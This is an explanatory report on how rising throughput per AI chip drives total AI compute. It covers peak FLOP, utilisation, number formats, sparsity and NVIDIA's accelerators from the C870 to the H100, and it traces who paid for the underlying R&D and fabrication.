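# Rising throughput per AI chip as a driver of AI compute, and who pays for it

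## What throughput per chip is, and how it enters total AI compute

Throughput per chip is the amount of arithmetic one AI processor can do in a second. Developers train AI models on thousands of these processors at once, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and nearly all of the work is multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers. The speed of each processor therefore directly affects how large a model a developer can train and how many people the model can serve.

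Engineers count AI arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), usually in trillions (TFLOP/s). "Chip" is a loose term for the hardware that does this arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, combines one large piece of processor silicon with several stacks of memory, while its newer Rubin GPU has two large pieces of processor silicon. An accelerator is the whole packaged unit the customer buys.

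### The compute identity

The arithmetic in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of accelerators × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Peak throughput is the maximum FLOP/s an accelerator can perform, according to its maker, and utilisation is the share of that maximum that a real job achieves. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives this equation as one way for developers to measure their training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same calculation in *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in a database of AI models, when a developer has published its hardware but not its total training compute.

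A hypothetical developer runs 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Together the accelerators have a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s and deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These round numbers are close to real ones. The Joint Research Centre puts the H100's peak near 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies roughly 70 days at 40% utilisation. Both runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

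Suppose the developer wants its next 90-day run to be twice as large, about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It can buy another 10,000 of the same accelerator, or wait until someone sells an accelerator with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and buy 10,000 of those. Both options double the compute if utilisation stays the same. But buying more accelerators takes money, electricity and a supplier with stock, while waiting depends on a designer finishing a faster accelerator and a factory being able to make it. Epoch AI has measured how much the number of accelerators, their speed and the length of training each contributed to the growth of training compute since 2018.

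Chip-time alone is a poor measure of compute for the same reason. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. A V100-day is one day of work by one V100, NVIDIA's 2017 accelerator. Epoch AI multiplied this chip-time by the V100's 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An H100 at the same utilisation would need about 320 days to do the same job. The identity gives a company's total AI compute when it is applied to every accelerator the company operates, including those that answer users' requests.

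### Utilisation

Peak throughput is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy on every clock cycle. Real workloads fall short of it because data arrives from memory too slowly, chips wait for one another across the network, and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

Chips fall short of their peak throughput even on an easy job such as multiplying very large square matrices. On that job, *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured 280 of the advertised 312 TFLOP/s (90%) on a single NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, and 65% of peak on one processor die in the AMD-based supercomputer Frontier. For the GH200, which pairs an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor, the paper uses NVIDIA's own benchmark figure of 82%.

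Utilisation is lower in large-scale training. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, and the Joint Research Centre gives 20–60% for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation in steady-state pretraining, or 18% when slow restarts are included, on NVIDIA B300s with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 21%, each B300 delivered about 470 TFLOP/s, which an H100 would match at 48% utilisation, so low utilisation can cancel the gain from a higher peak. One model's training is weak evidence about the B300 in general, and the report's utilisation figures count only the operations the model requires, not those the accelerators repeated.

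Peak throughput is an upper bound on useful work, but analysts use it because chipmakers publish it for every product, including old chips that nobody will test on a modern model.

### What peak throughput is made of

Peak throughput is itself a product:

peak throughput = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate

The clock is the regular pulse that synchronizes a chip's circuits. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the natural unit to count is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), a block of arithmetic circuits with its own small memory. Since 2017, the SMs in NVIDIA's main AI accelerators have included tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Their basic step, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, counts by convention as two FLOP.

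A worked answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, checks the formula against published specifications. The A100 has 108 SMs, each of which performs 2,048 FLOP per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1.41 billion cycles a second, this gives 312 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's stated figure. The PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card, has 114 SMs that each perform 4,096 FLOP per cycle. At 1.62 billion cycles a second, this gives 756 TFLOP/s. The faster SXM version, which large training clusters use, has 132 SMs and a peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

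The designer decides how many operations each SM performs per cycle by setting the width of the tensor cores and the number formats they accept. The foundry manufactures the chip, and its manufacturing process determines how small the transistors are and how fast they switch at a given power. The designer also chooses the number of SMs and the clock rate, within limits set by that process.

NVIDIA (2022) attributes the H100's throughput advantage over the A100, a little over sixfold, to four factors. The H100 has 22% more SMs, each SM does twice as much per cycle, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the rate again, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. The sixfold figure compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. With 16-bit numbers on both, the gain is about 3.2. NVIDIA credits the 4N process of its foundry, TSMC, with making room for the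 extra SMs and allowing the faster clock, which would leave a factor of four to design. But some of that factor also depends on the process, because wider tensor cores need more transistors, which a denser process supplies.

### Number formats, dense figures and sparse figures

A number format specifies how many bits represent each number and what those bits are used for. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which determines the range of sizes the format can express, and the rest hold the digits, which determine its precision. FP32 has 32 bits and FP16 has 16. BF16 also has 16, but uses more of them for the exponent. The H100 introduced FP8 in two layouts, one with four exponent bits and three digit bits, the other with five and two. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own 4-bit format.

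According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a designer can fit more operations per second into the same area. Halving the bits usually doubles peak throughput. The B300 is an exception, with a 4-bit peak about 3.1 times its 8-bit peak (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Shorter numbers also reduce accuracy, though often only a little. The Joint Research Centre judges a model trained in FP32 only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. FLOP counts don't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one.

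Throughput figures also depend on whether they assume sparsity. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. A sparse figure includes the skipped operations, so it is twice the dense figure, which counts only the operations the chip performs. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 SXM gives the sparse figure, marked with an asterisk, for most of the tensor-core formats that AI developers use.

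| Number format | Bits | Datasheet figure (TFLOP/s) | Dense figure (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 64 | 34 | 34 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 19 | 989 (sparse) | about 495 |
| FP16 and BF16, tensor cores | 16 | 1,979 (sparse) | 989 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 8 | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 |

The figure 1,979 is thus the H100's sparse peak in FP16 and its dense peak in FP8. Comparing one company's sparse 8-bit figure with another's dense 16-bit figure overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of four. For training, the dense figure is normally the right one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats sparse figures as relevant only to inference, which means running a finished model. The format matters just as much when estimating the compute used in old training runs. The developers of MedBERT, a medical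 model, reported training for a week on one V100 but didn't state the format or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI reckons that this omission alone could change the compute estimate fourfold.

### From wafer to accelerator

A foundry builds chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, by using light to project circuit patterns onto them layer by layer. It then cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2. These names are only labels, so no part of an N3 transistor has to measure three nanometres. A newer node offers more transistors per square millimetre, transistors that switch faster or use less power, or some mixture of these.

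A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit, which caps the size of a single die. The H100's die is close to that cap, at 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. To put more silicon in one accelerator, designers have to join dies together. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two dies at the reticle limit, connected by a fast link, with 336 billion transistors in total. Software can treat the pair as one processor.

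Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the processor dies and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Rubin uses a variant called CoWoS-L, according to *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* on the hardware site WhatPSU. The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of chips stacked vertically and placed close enough to the processor for thousands of short connections. The H100 has five stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes and supply up to 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At its peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the H100 can perform about 295 operations for each byte the memory supplies. A workload that performs fewer operations than this on each byte it fetches from HBM will leave tensor cores idle.

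### Who designs, makes and buys accelerators

NVIDIA designs accelerators and writes much of the software for them, but owns no chip factories (fabs). NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts 31,000 of its roughly 42,000 employees in research and development, and lists its dependence on other companies to manufacture, assemble, test and package its products among the risks to its business. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the dies; Rubin uses its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines to TSMC and the memory makers, and other equipment firms sell the tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer. NVIDIA named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the first buyers that would deploy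 Rubin. AI laboratories rent capacity from these and similar cloud companies or buy accelerators themselves. Each company pays for its own stage and tries to recover the money from its customers.

### Throughput per accelerator, per dollar, per watt and per area

The compute identity contains throughput per accelerator, but a buyer with a fixed budget cares more about throughput per dollar. For a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, throughput per watt matters more. When fabs are full, throughput per square millimetre of silicon determines how much compute the industry can get from the available wafers.

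These measures don't always rise together. Joining two copies of an existing die in one package doubles throughput per accelerator but leaves throughput per area unchanged. Power use also roughly doubles, so throughput per watt barely changes. Throughput per dollar depends on the price the maker sets. Raising the clock rate improves throughput per accelerator and per area but usually lowers throughput per watt, since faster switching tends to need a higher voltage. A shorter number format can improve all four measures for workloads that tolerate it.

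Real products also rank differently on different measures. Among the 47 accelerators in Epoch AI's 2023 study, NVIDIA's L40 had the highest FP32 throughput, both in total and per watt. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the highest FP32 throughput per dollar. The H100 beat both by a wide margin in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, which is what most developers were buying it for. Comparisons by price are the least reliable, because large buyers negotiate in private and may pay far from the list price.

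American export controls treat two of the measures separately. NVIDIA's annual report lists both a chip's "total processing performance" and its "performance density" among the parameters in the rules on sales to China. Performance density relates performance to silicon area, so a smaller die with lower total performance can still have a high density.

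## 2006 to 2016: graphics chips become general processors, paid for by gamers and phone buyers

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chipmakers expected smaller transistors to make processors faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out the reasoning in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. Moore's law is a separate observation, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling starts from the power a transistor uses when it switches:

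switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Suppose a new process shrinks every length on the chip by 30%. Each transistor then takes up about half the area, has 30% less capacitance, and can switch about 1.4 times as often. If the designer also cuts the voltage by 30%, each transistor uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Because twice as many transistors now fit in each square millimetre, a chip of the same size gives off about the same heat while running 40% faster.

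By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because current leaking through transistors that should be off had become a large part of a chip's power use. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, so a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, and leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. With the voltage fixed, each transistor in the example uses as much power as before, and heat per square millimetre doubles. Intel abandoned a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and clock rates have risen only slowly since.

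Transistors kept shrinking, however. Each new process still gave designers about twice as many, and the way to get more speed was to use them in parallel.

### Why many slow units win at matrix arithmetic

A conventional processor (CPU) has a few cores, each of which runs one sequence of instructions as fast as it can. Much of each core is used to predict which instruction comes next, reorder waiting instructions and keep data nearby. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that one instruction on an ARM CPU core takes about 250 picojoules of energy. The 16-bit integer addition it may carry out takes 0.032 picojoules, so the other 99.99% of the energy is overhead.

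Matrix arithmetic needs very little of that machinery. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices produces a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products, and no result depends on any other. The multiplications and additions total two billion FLOP, all in one repeating pattern. A GPU can fetch a single instruction and apply it to many pairs of numbers at once, which spreads the overhead of each instruction over many operations. Each input is also used in 1,000 multiplications, so a chip that keeps it nearby avoids fetching it again. This saves a lot of energy, because by Dally's figures reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules and multiplying it takes 3.7.

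Slower clocks save some energy too, since a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Two units at half the clock rate and 80% of the voltage do the work of one fast unit for 64% of the power. They need twice the silicon, but the industry still had more of it every year. By 2010 NVIDIA was telling shareholders that GPUs beat clusters of CPUs on both cost and power for parallel work. This was a vendor's claim, but it was consistent with the physics.

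The GPUs of this period removed only part of the overhead. Dally estimates that for a 16-bit multiply-add, fetching and decoding the instruction and its data used 30 picojoules, while the arithmetic itself used 1.5. Tensor cores reduced this remaining overhead from 2017. Parallel units also help little when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, which is one reason a data-centre GPU still works alongside a host CPU.

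### From the C870 to the P100

Early GPUs had separate circuits for each stage of drawing a picture, such as positioning shapes and colouring pixels. If a scene had many shapes and few pixels, some circuits sat idle. In 2006 NVIDIA replaced these specialised circuits with identical cores that could do either job, grouped into streaming multiprocessors. The cores could also do arithmetic unrelated to graphics. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, let scientists program them in a version of C, whereas previously they had to express their calculations as drawing operations.

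The C870, from 2007, was NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU. The table follows the line to 2016, and its last three peak figures come from Dally's slides. TSMC made all four chips.

| Accelerator | Process | Die (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Cores | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Gaming card with the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (2007) | 90 nm | about 480 | 0.68 | 128 | 0.35 (FP32) | GeForce 8800 GTX |
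| K20X (2012) | 28 nm | about 550 | 7.1 | 2,688 | 3.94 (FP32) | GeForce GTX Titan |
| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | 601 | 8.0 | 3,072 | 6.84 (FP32) | GeForce GTX Titan X |
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 610 | 15.3 | 3,584 | 21.2 (FP16) | none |

The P100's peak FP32 throughput is 10.6 TFLOP/s, about 31 times the C870's. Over those nine years, the number of cores grew 28-fold, while the clock rate rose only about 10%, from 1.35 to 1.48 gigahertz, and each core still did one multiply-add per cycle. The transistor count grew about 22-fold on a die only a quarter larger, so most of the FP32 gain came from denser manufacturing that made room for more cores. Power also rose, from the 171 watts that Del Sozzo and colleagues give for the C870 to 300 watts for the P100. They note that during the heyday of Dennard scaling, CPUs had improved without such an increase in power.

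Some design changes in between don't show up in the peak figures. NVIDIA added hardware for 64-bit arithmetic in 2008, which scientific simulations need. In 2010 it adopted fused multiply-add, which rounds only the final sum, whereas the older circuit also rounded the product. Both versions count as two FLOP, so the change improved accuracy without changing the peak.

The M40 is the best evidence of how much design could raise throughput without a new process. It has 13% more transistors than the K20X on the same 28-nanometre process, but its FP32 peak is 74% higher. Most of the gain came from a clock about 1.5 times as fast, and the rest from extra cores. NVIDIA also removed most of the 64-bit hardware. The M40 does 64-bit arithmetic at one thirty-second of its FP32 rate, compared with a third for the K20X. This made it a poor chip for simulations but had almost no effect on neural networks.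 For buyers who wanted more throughput per board, NVIDIA put two chips on the K80, but the link between them was slow and programs had to treat them as two GPUs.

Throughput in Dally's series roughly triples from the M40 to the P100, from 6.84 to 21.2, but a factor of two comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the gain is 1.55 times. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs before the P100 could handle 16-bit arithmetic only through software emulation. Each P100 core can process two 16-bit numbers in place of one 32-bit number, which doubles the rate.

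The P100 was also the first in the line to use HBM. It can read about 720 gigabytes a second from memory, 2.5 times the M40's 288. Unusually, memory bandwidth grew faster than FP32 throughput, so programs limited by memory bandwidth sped up by more than the increase in peak FP32 throughput.

### Gamers and NVIDIA's research budget

The first three chips in the table also went into gaming cards, so gamers helped pay for the same chips that data centres bought. The P100's chip never became a GeForce product, but it used the same Pascal architecture as NVIDIA's 2016 gaming cards. AI researchers also bought gaming cards. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew much of the field to GPUs, on two GeForce GTX 580s.

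NVIDIA began betting on parallel computing around 2006 and couldn't always afford it. The company lost $68 million in fiscal 2010, which ended in January 2010. Two years later its revenue reached $4.0 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited most of the growth to separate graphics processors for gamers, designers and scientists in NVIDIA's *2012 Annual Review* (2012). Kepler, the architecture of the K20X, went on sale to gamers first. Its gaming cards cost from $99 to $999, according to NVIDIA's *2013 Annual Report* (2013).

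Scientists were the other early market. By 2012 NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs were in three of the world's five fastest supercomputers, and the number of applications that could use them had grown from a handful to more than 80 in two years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory chose them for its Titan machine, so some public money reached NVIDIA through laboratory budgets. That money was small next to gaming revenue, as the figures in NVIDIA's *2017 Annual Review* (2017) show. The R&D row below is total revenue multiplied by the share NVIDIA reports spending on research and development.

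| $ million, fiscal year ending in January | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming revenue | 2,058 | 2,818 | 4,060 |
| Data-centre revenue | 317 | 339 | 830 |
| Total revenue | 4,682 | 5,010 | 6,910 |
| R&D expense (approximate) | 1,360 | 1,330 | 1,460 |

Gaming brought in 44% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2015 and 59% in fiscal 2017. Data centres brought in 7% in fiscal 2015 and 2016, and 12% in fiscal 2017. These shares could understate how much data centres contributed to funding R&D, since accelerators may have had higher profit margins than gaming products. But even if all data-centre revenue had been profit, it would have covered only about a quarter of R&D in fiscal 2015 and 2016, the years just before the P100 reached customers.

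Some of that R&D went into Tegra processors for phones, tablets and cars, and NVIDIA's accounts don't divide R&D between products. NVIDIA charged core engineering to the GPU business and charged Tegra only for the extra teams it needed. Even so, the GPU business made an operating profit of $1.1 billion in fiscal 2015, while Tegra lost $254 million. Phone buyers therefore did little to fund GPUs through NVIDIA itself.

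Intel also paid NVIDIA $264 million a year under a patent agreement from 2011, nearly as much as data-centre customers spent in fiscal 2015. The US federal research tax credit reduced NVIDIA's tax by $34 million to $52 million a year. NVIDIA spent about $2.8 billion on dividends and share repurchases over the three years, so sales, not new share capital, funded its R&D.

NVIDIA's revenue began to shift towards data centres as the P100 reached customers. Quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $97 million to $296 million in the year to January 2017, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. Gaming revenue in the quarter ending that January was $1,348 million.

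### Phone chips and the cost of a process node

NVIDIA's R&D budget paid for designs, but TSMC had to develop the manufacturing process and equip the fabs. Most of that cost is the same however many wafers TSMC sells. If a node costs $10 billion to develop and equip, that comes to $5,000 a wafer over two million wafers, or $50,000 a wafer over 200,000. A foundry can reach the higher volume because many customers share one process. Each customer pays for its own design and for the masks that carry its circuit patterns, and the price of each wafer includes a share of everything else.

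NVIDIA was far too small to support a node alone. Its cost of sales in fiscal 2015 was about $2.1 billion, which included memory, boards, packaging and testing as well as wafers. TSMC's revenue in 2014 was about $25 billion, so NVIDIA can't have supplied more than about 8% of it. Communications chips, most of them for phones, made up more than half of TSMC's revenue by the middle of the decade.

Phone chips also suit a new process better than large GPUs do. Random defects spoil a greater share of large dies than of small ones. A simple model of the share of working dies is

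yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At a hypothetical 0.3 defects per square centimetre on a young process, 74% of 100-square-millimetre phone chips would work, but only 16% of P100-sized dies would. If the defect rate fell to 0.1, the shares would rise to 90% and 54%. NVIDIA can use some faulty dies by switching off damaged multiprocessors, but it still benefits when another customer uses a new process first. TSMC was making Apple's A9 phone chip on its 16-nanometre process in 2015, the year before the P100. Those orders helped pay for the fabs and gave TSMC's engineers wafers to learn from.

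### ASML's co-investment programme

Even the largest chipmakers chose to share the cost of lithography. The best production machines of 2012 used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, many times larger than the features engineers wanted to print. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print much finer patterns, but producing enough of it was proving very hard. In October 2012 ASML had six pre-production EUV machines at customer sites, and a weak light source was limiting the output of their successor. That month ASML announced an agreement to merge with Cymer, which made light sources.

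In July 2012, ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares and, separately, to help fund its research over five years (ASML, 2012). Intel joined first, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August.

| Customer | Research funding (€ million) | Payment for shares (€ million) | Stake in ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 829 | about 2,510 | 15% |
| TSMC | 276 | 838 | 5% |
| Samsung | 276 | 503 | 3% |
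| Total | about 1,380 | about 3,850 | 23% |

At most about €830 million of the three companies' money was pledged to EUV, although the two money columns add up to more than €5 billion. ASML passed all the money from the shares on to its other shareholders, which left €1.38 billion for research. Of Intel's part of that, €553 million was for machines to handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted, and €277 million was for EUV. TSMC and Samsung contributed to next-generation lithography in general, so not all of their money was necessarily for EUV.

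ASML paid most of its research costs itself. For the first quarter of 2014, it expected to spend about €280 million on R&D and to record about €20 million, or 7%, in contributions from the three customers. The pledges probably helped ASML beyond the cash, because Intel also committed to advance orders for EUV machines. Those orders gave ASML some assurance of a market for a technology that didn't yet work well enough for mass production.

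ASML promised to sell the results to every chipmaker without restriction, so companies that had paid nothing would also benefit. The three that paid earned their money mainly from PC processors, memory, and chips for phones and other electronics. Chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019, after what ASML called a 20-year journey, and none of the accelerators from the C870 to the P100 used it.

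## 2017 to 2023: tensor cores, smaller numbers and the thousandfold gain

### How a tensor core works

In May 2017 NVIDIA announced the V100, its first accelerator with tensor cores. These cores do far more arithmetic per instruction, which cut the overhead that remained in earlier GPUs.

A tensor core computes

D = A × B + C

where all four letters stand for 4 × 4 matrices. D has 16 entries, and each one is the sum of four products plus the matching entry of C. The whole calculation therefore takes 64 multiply-adds. Each of the V100's tensor cores performs 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, according to NVIDIA (2017), so it can finish one such calculation every cycle. An ordinary core on the same chip does one 32-bit multiply-add in that time.

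The V100 has eight tensor cores in each streaming multiprocessor (SM), which together perform 1,024 FLOP per cycle. With 80 SMs running at 1.53 billion cycles a second, its peak is 125 TFLOP/s, compared with the P100's 16-bit peak of 21.2 TFLOP/s.

The chip fetches and decodes only one instruction for all 64 multiply-adds. It also needs fewer inputs. Done separately, 64 multiplications would need 128 input numbers, but A and B contain only 32 in total, and the tensor core uses each one four times. Software splits larger matrices into tiles. In CUDA, programmers can call a 16 × 16 multiplication, which 32 threads carry out together as 64 of the 4 × 4 calculations.

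Dally's slides put numbers on the saving. His estimate of the overhead is 30 picojoules for every instruction, whatever the amount of arithmetic.

| Instruction | What it does | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 95% |
| HDP4A | four multiply-adds, summed | 6 | 83% |
| HMMA | 16-bit matrix multiply-accumulate | 110 | 21% |
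| IMMA | 8-bit integer matrix multiply-accumulate | 160 | 16% |

Dally's 2,000% overhead for HFMA is relative to the arithmetic alone, while his 22% for HMMA only fits as a share of the total, so the table uses shares of the total throughout. If one HMMA instruction covers the 64 multiply-adds described above, each multiply-add uses about 2.2 picojoules including overhead, roughly a fourteenth of the 31.5 for a separate HFMA. The estimates are for a 45-nanometre process, much older than the V100's, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute values.

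Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication. NVIDIA measured the V100 at more than nine times the speed of the P100 on that operation, while ordinary FP32 throughput rose by only half. A program that spends 90% of its time on the P100 multiplying matrices would run six times as fast on the V100 if that part ran nine times as fast and the rest 1.5 times as fast. Further gains in matrix arithmetic would speed up the whole program less and less, because the remaining work would take up a growing share of the running time.

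### Why fewer bits give more throughput

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication. Every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and an FP16 number has 11, counting a leading 1 that neither format stores. The squares are 576 and 121, a ratio of 4.8. Dally's figures for circuit area, from designs for a TSMC 45-nanometre process, have almost exactly this ratio.

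| Number format | Multiplier area (µm²) | Multiplication energy (pJ) | Adder area (µm²) | Addition energy (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 7,700 | 3.7 | 4,184 | 0.9 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1,640 | 1.1 | 1,360 | 0.4 |
| 8-bit integer | 282 | 0.2 | 36 | 0.03 |

A 16-bit multiplier is 4.7 times smaller than a 32-bit one, and an 8-bit integer multiplier is nearly six times smaller again. Yet halving the bits usually only doubles a GPU's peak throughput, because the same registers and wires can carry only twice as many half-size numbers to the multipliers. The A100's dense peaks fit this explanation. They are 156 trillion operations a second for inputs stored in 32 bits, 312 for 16 bits, 624 for 8 bits and 1,248 for 4 bits, so the number of input bits per second is the same in every case. The circuits that add up the products also don't shrink in proportion, because they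 usually keep more bits than the inputs have.

### How developers limit the loss of accuracy

Short formats lose precision and range. Rounding to FP16 changes a number by at most about one part in 2,000. In the H100's FP8 layouts, the error can reach one part in 16 for E4M3 (four exponent bits and three digit bits) and one part in eight for E5M2. The smallest positive number FP16 can represent is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so anything much smaller becomes zero. Many gradients, the values used during training to adjust the network's weights (its learned numbers), can be that small.

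How a format divides its bits also affects the error. In Dally's comparison of 4-bit formats, the worst rounding error is 33% for integers, since 1.5 must become 1 or 2, but 13% for a floating-point layout and 9% for one that stores logarithms.

Mixed precision avoids much of the damage by multiplying short numbers and adding up the products in a longer format. The V100's tensor cores take FP16 inputs, compute each product in full and can keep the running total in FP32. The longer total matters because neural networks add up thousands of products at a time. Above 2,048, neighbouring FP16 numbers are at least 2 apart, so an FP16 total that goes up by 1 at a time stops growing at 2,048, while an FP32 total can reach about 16.8 million.

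Training in FP16 also requires two adjustments outside the tensor core. Developers usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, because one training step may change a weight by a ten-thousandth of its value, and FP16 would round that change away. They also multiply the training error by a large constant before computing gradients, so that small gradients stay above FP16's lower limit, and then divide the gradients by the same constant.

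These precautions slowed adoption. When the A100 came out, three years after the V100, NVIDIA (2020) wrote that the default arithmetic for AI training was still FP32 without tensor cores. A developer who kept that default got at best 15.7 TFLOP/s from a V100, an eighth of its advertised peak. The A100 added TF32, a format in which tensor cores take FP32 numbers, drop 13 of their 23 fraction bits before multiplying, and return an FP32 result. Existing programs needed no changes, and the peak rate was ten times the V100's in FP32. The A100 also added BF16, which has the same range as FP32 and so makes gradient scaling largely unnecessary.

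FP8 needs scaling much more than FP16 does. According to NVIDIA, the H100's Transformer Engine, a combination of software and tensor-core hardware, selects FP8 or 16-bit arithmetic for each layer of a network and rescales the numbers to fit. Suppose the values in a layer never exceed 0.02. E4M3 covers magnitudes from about 0.002 to 448, so most of these values would round to zero or to one of the few values the format has just above zero. Multiplying them all by 16,384 moves the largest to about 328 and spreads the others across the format's range. The tensor core multiplies the scaled numbers and adds up the products in FP16 or FP32, and the software then removes the scale factor. A layer that still loses too much accuracy can stay in 16 bits, at half the speed. At launch, the claim that large language models keep their accuracy under this scheme came from NVIDIA, which sells the chip.

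### Structured sparsity and its unused doubling

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and setting them to zero barely changes the output. But skipping multiplications by zero saves little if the zeros fall in irregular places. In his talk *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) called a real energy saving from sparsity "surprisingly difficult" to achieve, because handling irregular data easily uses more energy than skipping the arithmetic saves. He said two research chips built for sparse networks, EIE and SCNN, brought only marginal gains at the level of the whole system.

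The A100 avoids the irregularity by requiring at least two zeros in every four neighbouring weights, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. For example, if the weights are 0.9, −0.02, 0.1 and −0.7, pruning sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a two-bit label for its position. The tensor core uses the labels to select the two matching inputs, so it does two multiplications instead of four. With 16-bit weights, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36.

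Developers train a network normally, prune it to the 2:4 pattern, and then train it further so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. NVIDIA reports virtually no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks. But the doubling is available only to developers who take these extra steps, and only when running the finished model, because during most of training nobody yet knows which weights will matter. In 2020 NVIDIA described sparse training without a loss of accuracy as an active area of research.

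Even a pruned model may not run twice as fast. The pattern applies to weights, but some matrix multiplications in a language model combine two sets of intermediate results that developers can't prune in advance. A higher arithmetic rate also doesn't help when the chip is waiting for data from memory. Compressed weights do reduce memory traffic, which may help more in that case.

### From the V100 to the H100

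The table gives dense 16-bit figures, with the H100 in its SXM version. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Accelerator | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | TSMC process | Die (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Power (W) | TFLOP/s per watt | TFLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 12 nm FFN | 815 | 21.1 | 300 | 0.42 | 5.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | N7 | 826 | 54.2 | 400 | 0.78 | 5.8 |
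| H100 (2022) | 989 | 4N | 814 | 80 | 700 | 1.41 | 12.4 |

Throughput rose 7.9-fold in five years on dies of nearly the same size. Transistor count rose 3.8-fold and power 2.3-fold.

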